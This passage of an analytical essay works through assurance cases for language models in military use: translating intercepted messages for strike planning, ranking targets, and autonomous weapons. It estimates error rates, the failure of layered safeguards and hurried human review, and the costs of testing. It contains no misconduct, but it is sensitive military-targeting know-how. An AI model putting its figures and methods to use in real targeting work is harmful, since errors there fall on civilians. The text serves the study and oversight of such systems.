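| Hazard definition | The list of material errors covers every kind that could change a strike | Planners, lawyers and linguists trace past strikes back to the messages behind them | A remark may become material only later, when someone considers bombing the house it was about |
| Model error | The model makes a material error in at most 2% of items | Linguists check a random sample from the district | People there start using words that the sample did not contain |
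| Source check | A program that compares each statement with a quoted passage misses at most 10% of errors | The team runs real errors through the program | Omissions and mistranslations pass the check |
| Second model | A separate translation exposes all but 10% of the remaining errors | The team tests it on errors that the source check missed | Both models misunderstand the same phrase |
| Analyst review | The analyst notices all but 10% of what is left | Planted errors, at the normal workload | The analyst can't read the original and has two minutes |
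| Change control | Nobody changes the tool without new tests | A record of versions, settings and approvals | The military's own policy demands new models within weeks |
| Monitoring | The unit notices within a month if the uncaught error rate exceeds the limit | Rehearsals with a deliberately worsened model | An audit of affordable size is too small to detect the rise |

The team can partly answer the defeater about hazard definition by counting every error about a person, place, time, number or negation as material, regardless of how the message is later used. Linguists can apply that rule without predicting that use. The rule also raises the measured error rate, because many of the errors it counts will turn out to be harmless.

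For the claim about model error, 28 errors in a random sample of 2,000 items would be few enough, and checking the sample would take 500 hours. The sample has to come from the region where the system will be used. Wood and colleagues describe an audio tool from the American company Primer that, according to its marketing, isolates Russian speech, translates it and condenses it into bullet points. They point out that a system that has not learned the local way of speaking can flag a harmless phrase as suspicious. Published benchmarks are a poor substitute for the sample. Kane and Chaudhry cite one on which frontier models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual queries, but that range is too wide to help and the task is different.

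Change control depends partly on contracts. The White House memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would rule out silent updates by the vendor, but the military also wants new models quickly. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now named, makes its 30-day deadline for deploying new models a primary criterion for buying them. An army could freeze one version for targeting and give everyone else the newest, but in the same strategy the department objects to working with models that are even months old.

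Monitoring is harder than it sounds because uncaught errors are rare. Suppose the true rate has risen to seven in 10,000, and linguists audit 300 accepted items a month. The chance that they find nothing wrong is

(1 − 0.0007)³⁰⁰ ≈ 81 percent.

Auditors would need to check nearly 4,300 items for a 95 percent chance of finding even one error. Monitoring the earlier steps, for example by counting how often the two models disagree, takes less work.

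Somebody also has to do the monitoring. In a congressional watchdog's report, officials said Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (covered in Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects surveyed included weapons for target recognition.

### The arithmetic

If the safeguards act one after another, then

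uncaught error rate = model error rate × share missed by the source check × share missed by the second model × share missed by the analyst.

With the assumed figures, that is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00002, or 0.002 percent. The tool leaves one uncaught error in 50,000 items, which is one-fifth of the limit, so the case passes.

Now suppose that the second model shares half of the first model's remaining errors, and that a hurried analyst misses 70 percent of the errors that get through to review. The source check still misses only 10 percent. The rate of uncaught errors is then 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.0007, or 0.07 percent. The case fails because this is seven uncaught errors in 10,000 items, and the limit is one. The last row of the table adds the assumption that only 30 percent of errors break a rule that the source check can apply.

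| Source check misses | Second model misses | Analyst misses | Uncaught errors in 10,000 items | One wrongful strike about every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.2 | 21 years |
| 10% | 50% | 70% | 7 | 7 months |
| 70% | 50% | 70% | 49 | month |

The language model is the same in every row. If the vendor halved the model's error rate, the middle row would still have 3.5 uncaught errors and still fail. To pass with those safeguards, the model could make a material error in at most one of every 350 items.

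A 70 percent miss rate is within the range that the experiments on human review found, and war adds time pressure. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley that American forces used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in Iran within 96 hours. That is an average of about one target every three minutes, but many officers shared the work, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised the concern about time pressure at a hearing in Washington in September.

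### Measuring safeguards in sequence

A team could test each safeguard separately, find that each misses 10 percent of errors, and still badly underestimate how many errors get past all of them, because each safeguard removes the easy errors and passes on the hard ones.

Suppose that 180 of the model's 200 monthly errors are easy to catch, such as a wrong house number, and 20 are hard, such as a slang word with a second meaning. Each safeguard misses 2 percent of the easy errors and 80 percent of the hard ones. On a fresh batch, each therefore misses 9.8 percent. In use, they perform like this:

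| Safeguard | Easy errors that reach it | Hard errors that reach it | Errors it misses | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source check | 180 | 20 | 19.6 | 10% |
| Second model | 3.6 | 16 | 12.9 | 66% |
| Analyst | 0.07 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 80% |

Multiplying the three separate test results predicts 0.2 uncaught errors a month. The actual number is ten, ten times the limit, even though nothing has broken and every test result was accurate.

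The team therefore has to test the second model on errors that got past the source check, and the analyst on errors that got past both. In this example, only about 13 of the 200 errors reach the analyst. Even if analysts caught every error that reached them, the team would need 29 such errors to show that analysts miss fewer than one in ten. To collect 29, the team would need about 450 genuine errors, and linguists would have to check about 22,500 items to find those.

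### What an end-to-end test would cost

Given that much effort, the team might as well test the whole arrangement at once. It would feed in real items, let the safeguards and analysts work at their normal pace, and have linguists compare every accepted summary with the original. By the formula for failure-free trials, the team needs 29,956 items without an uncaught material error.

| Work | Hours |
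|---|---|
| Analysts review 29,956 items at 2 minutes each | 1,000 |
| Linguists check them at 15 minutes each | 7,500 |
| Total | 8,500 |

If an hour costs $100, the test costs $850,000, less than a single Tomahawk missile. The larger obstacles are staff and time. The work would occupy five or six people who know the dialect for a year, and the army presumably wants them elsewhere. Collecting enough items from the district would also take three months, unless the army has kept old recordings.

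A good tool may also fail the test. If the true rate is one uncaught error in 50,000 items, as in the optimistic version of the case, the tool has only a 55 percent chance of getting through 29,956 items without one. Planning from the start for about 47,400 items, with one error allowed, raises the chance of passing to about 75 percent and the cost to $1.3 million.

Testing the safeguards on planted errors takes less work. If the model errs in 2 percent of items, the safeguards together must miss no more than one error in 200, and catching 598 errors in a row would support that claim. Finding 598 genuine errors takes about 29,900 items, so using real ones saves no work. If linguists instead write the errors, at 15 minutes each, and hide them among ordinary items, the test needs about 1,150 hours. But linguists will probably invent errors that a careful reader can notice, and the result depends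 on the ones that are hard to notice.

A new model every month would require a new test each time, although the army could reuse the originals and the linguists' notes. Standard test methods would also help, and the White House asked for them by early October 2026 in its memorandum.

### Nominating and ranking targets

In function (b), the model, the district and the safeguards stay the same, but the tool ranks possible targets instead. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Tucker (2026) reports on a tool meant for similar work and on continuing concerns about the power and governance of such software agents.

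A target nomination makes factual claims, such as "this building houses a radar", that are true or false. The ranking also contains preferences, such as striking the radar before the fuel depot, that depend on what the commander wants to achieve, so it may not have one correct answer. Suppose two experienced officers compare the same pairs of targets and disagree on 30 percent of them. An error rate is meaningful only if each pair has one right answer. In that case, at least one officer is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 15 percent, and nobody can use their judgments as an answer key to verify an error rate of one in 10,000.

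The team could narrow the claim to the facts behind a nomination: what the building is, when anyone last saw the target, and who else is nearby. A commander can judge whether a ranking fits the plan, and a military lawyer can judge whether a strike would be lawful on the information given, but neither can tell from the model's summary whether that information is true. The adjudicators should be investigators with security clearance who work outside the command and have the original files and plenty of time.

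Even investigators will leave some nominations unresolved. If they examine 300 and find six wrong and 60 impossible to settle, the error rate is between 2 and 22 percent. An honest assurance case would include both figures. Investigators will also learn more about the sites that the army struck than about those the model ranked low, so mistakes in ranking sites low may never be discovered.

The safeguards are also weaker. The source check can confirm that the reasons for a nomination appear in the files, but it can't check the order of the list. A second model that produces the same order may have learned the same preferences. Errors from function (a) also accumulate. If a nomination rests on 20 summaries and each meets the limit of one uncaught error in 10,000, the chance that at least one is materially wrong is about one in 500. If the rate is seven in 10,000, the chance is one in 72.

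### Removing the analyst

Function (c) removes the analyst's check from the calculation. With the optimistic figures, the rate becomes 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or two uncaught errors in 10,000 outputs, which is twice the limit. In function (a), only one uncaught error in 50 led to a wrongful strike, because planners had other information and other chances to notice the error. In function (c), a weapon acts on the output directly. If every uncaught error leads to a wrongful strike, 10,000 outputs produce two such strikes instead of 0.004, or 500 times as many. Even this estimate is generous, because the 2 percent figure came from translating messages and is not evidence about a model that interprets camera images.

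The analyst's absence also weakens claims that don't mention the analyst. When the two models disagreed about a translation, a linguist settled it. Nobody can do that on board a weapon, so the only cautious response to a disagreement is to hold fire. Monitoring needs a log, but a missile destroys its own log and a jammed drone can't transmit one. Change control, however, may get easier because the army can freeze the software before launch.

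ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, considers lost communications the strongest military argument for autonomy. A weapon without autonomy may be useless when jammed. But nobody can call back an autonomous weapon while it is jammed, and ARI concludes that the arguments for and against autonomy rest on the same facts.

An assurance case can't rely on American policy to put a person back in the decision chain. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explains that the original directive did not require a human in the decision cycle, although a colonel who worked on defences against drones had said publicly that it did.

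How feasible an assurance case is depends heavily on the target. The Phalanx gun protects a ship by shooting at incoming missiles. A case for it can define the hazard by speed, heading and distance, which radar measures directly, and the navy can test the gun by firing dummy missiles at it on a range. According to ARI, older systems such as Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why they fired. A narrow task and readable code make it possible to write a case, but the Patriot shootings of 2003 show that they are not enough to make a system safe. A language model has no obvious role in such systems.

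Attacks on people are at the other extreme. Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on what they are doing and whether they are wounded or have just surrendered. No simple instrument measures any of this, so a runtime monitor has nothing reliable to compare with the model's judgement.

| Claim | (a) Translating | (b) Ranking targets | (c) Defending a ship against missiles | (c) Attacking people |
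|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard definition | Linguists and planners can list the errors | Possible for facts, not for the order | Possible in terms of speed, heading and distance | Depends on conduct and status |
| Model error | Linguists can measure it | Investigators can measure part of it | The navy can measure it on a range | Many cases have no agreed answer |
| Source check | Compares the summary with the transcript | Checks the reasons only | Simple rules can check radar data | Nothing simple to check against |
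| Second model | Helps if its errors differ | May share the same preferences | A different sensor can do this job | May misread the same scene |
| Analyst review | Weak when hurried | Weak when hurried | Seconds at most | None |
| Change control | Difficult with monthly updates | Difficult with monthly updates | Freeze the software | Freeze the software |
| Monitoring | Linguists audit samples | Outcomes are often disputed | The ship keeps the records | The log may be lost with the weapon |

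Anti-vehicle weapons fall somewhere in between. Wood and colleagues discuss a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm was reportedly trained on more than 800,000 frames, which is less than ten hours of footage at ordinary film speed. The developers probably chose the frames carefully, but an assessor would still want to know how many different tanks, landscapes and burnt-out wrecks they show.

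ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defence. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obviously wrong attack but not to open a single source, so the requirement would earn almost no credit in the trial case.

### Prohibition

A ban has the practical advantage of working even when nobody can measure anything, because it doesn't depend on linguists, accurate logs or a well-staffed test office, all of which a military can lose to budget cuts. The last column of the table, where nearly every claim no longer has evidence, supports Cummings's proposed ban on generative AI in weapon control. The trial case gives much less support for banning function (a), which fails with weak safeguards but could pass with good ones.

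An international ban is not close. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a conference in Geneva ended on November 21 without launching treaty negotiations, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but its content is unclear and its legal status is unsettled.

### Existing limits, unchanged

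Khlaaf and Myers West would hold language models to the risk thresholds that already apply to other safety-critical systems. The best reason is that a limit is useful only if it isn't relaxed when a new technology can't meet it, since a strike on the wrong house does the family the same harm even if the technology is new.

This approach is extremely strict when applied to the trial case. Over five years the tool handles 600,000 items. Even the optimistic version leaves 12 uncaught errors, which produce an expected 0.24 wrongful strikes. If each strike kills someone, the chance of at least one fatal strike is about 21 percent, which falls in the highest probability band in MIL-STD-882E's examples. To get below the standard's one-in-a-million line, the tool could leave no more than one uncaught error in 12 billion items. No team of human linguists could meet that limit either, so it would rule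 out both the old way of working and the new one unless a senior official accepted the risk, as the standard allows.

### Judging each use separately

The trial case supports Wood and colleagues' call to judge each system by the job it does. The same model with the same error rate can pass or fail as a translator, can't be fully assessed as a ranker of targets, and has almost no assurance case as a weapon that attacks people.

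They also observe in a footnote that intelligence tools and target-nomination tools can make the same mistakes, and that the problem differs in scale only because one output matters more. That explanation seems incomplete, because the uses also differ in whether anyone can discover the mistake. A linguist can settle whether a translation was right, but two competent officers may never agree on a ranking.

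The weakness of this position is that uses don't stay separate. An analyst using a translation tool can ask it which caller looks most dangerous, and it will probably answer. The unit is then using the tool for function (b) with an assurance case that covers only function (a). ARI proposes certification before a contract is awarded, which would make vendors document known failures and appropriate uses. The army would still have to block the other uses in software, because busy people will not keep checking a document.

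### Rapid fielding with human approval

The Department of War's strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Part of the argument is military, because a side that waits for perfect evidence may lose lives to an enemy that doesn't. According to Klare, American officers see Maven's speed as a way to disable Iranian forces before they can recover.

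The better argument for the tool, at least for function (a), is that it would read messages that nobody reads now. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 monthly items mention civilians living near a possible target, and linguists can read only 1,000 items, chosen at random. They will find about five of the 50. A model that reads everything and overlooks a fifth of the 50 will find 40. Anyone who rejects the tool for failing the limit has to account for the roughly 35 additional items that would be missed without it.

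This is a strong reply, and people who hold the other positions tend to ignore it. It works only if planners use the extra information to call off strikes as readily as to propose them. A tool that reads ten times as many messages will also find many more possible targets, some of them based on errors.

The human approval that Admiral Cooper promised is supposed to deal with that. In the same statement, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he said that AI can turn work that took hours or days into seconds. The strategy does not mention human approval, and it plans for AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". In the trial case, approval by an analyst who misses 70 percent of errors reduces the risk by a factor of only 1.4. Approval could reduce the risk much more if the analyst had the original, a linguist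 and half an hour, but then much of the speed would be lost.

Habli and colleagues advocate safety cases, but they acknowledge critics' complaint that we lack robust evidence that such cases work as a form of regulation. A supporter of rapid fielding could fairly ask why the army should wait for one. The strategy's alternative is to give operators tools, gather feedback within days and keep improving the tools. That may work well for a planning tool that suggests a plane with too little fuel, because the crew will notice. Feedback is much poorer when a summary leaves out a family, because the analyst never learns that anything was missing. Kane and Chaudhry add that operators lose trust in a model whose failures nobody has mapped and then bypass it, so skipping the tests may not save time.

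The strategy requires monthly reports on how fast its leading projects deploy, along with measures of how much people use AI and how it affects the mission, but it does not require an error rate. The same reports could include a monthly count of planted errors caught and missed. Each test takes 1,150 hours, but one unit could start with a smaller version next month.
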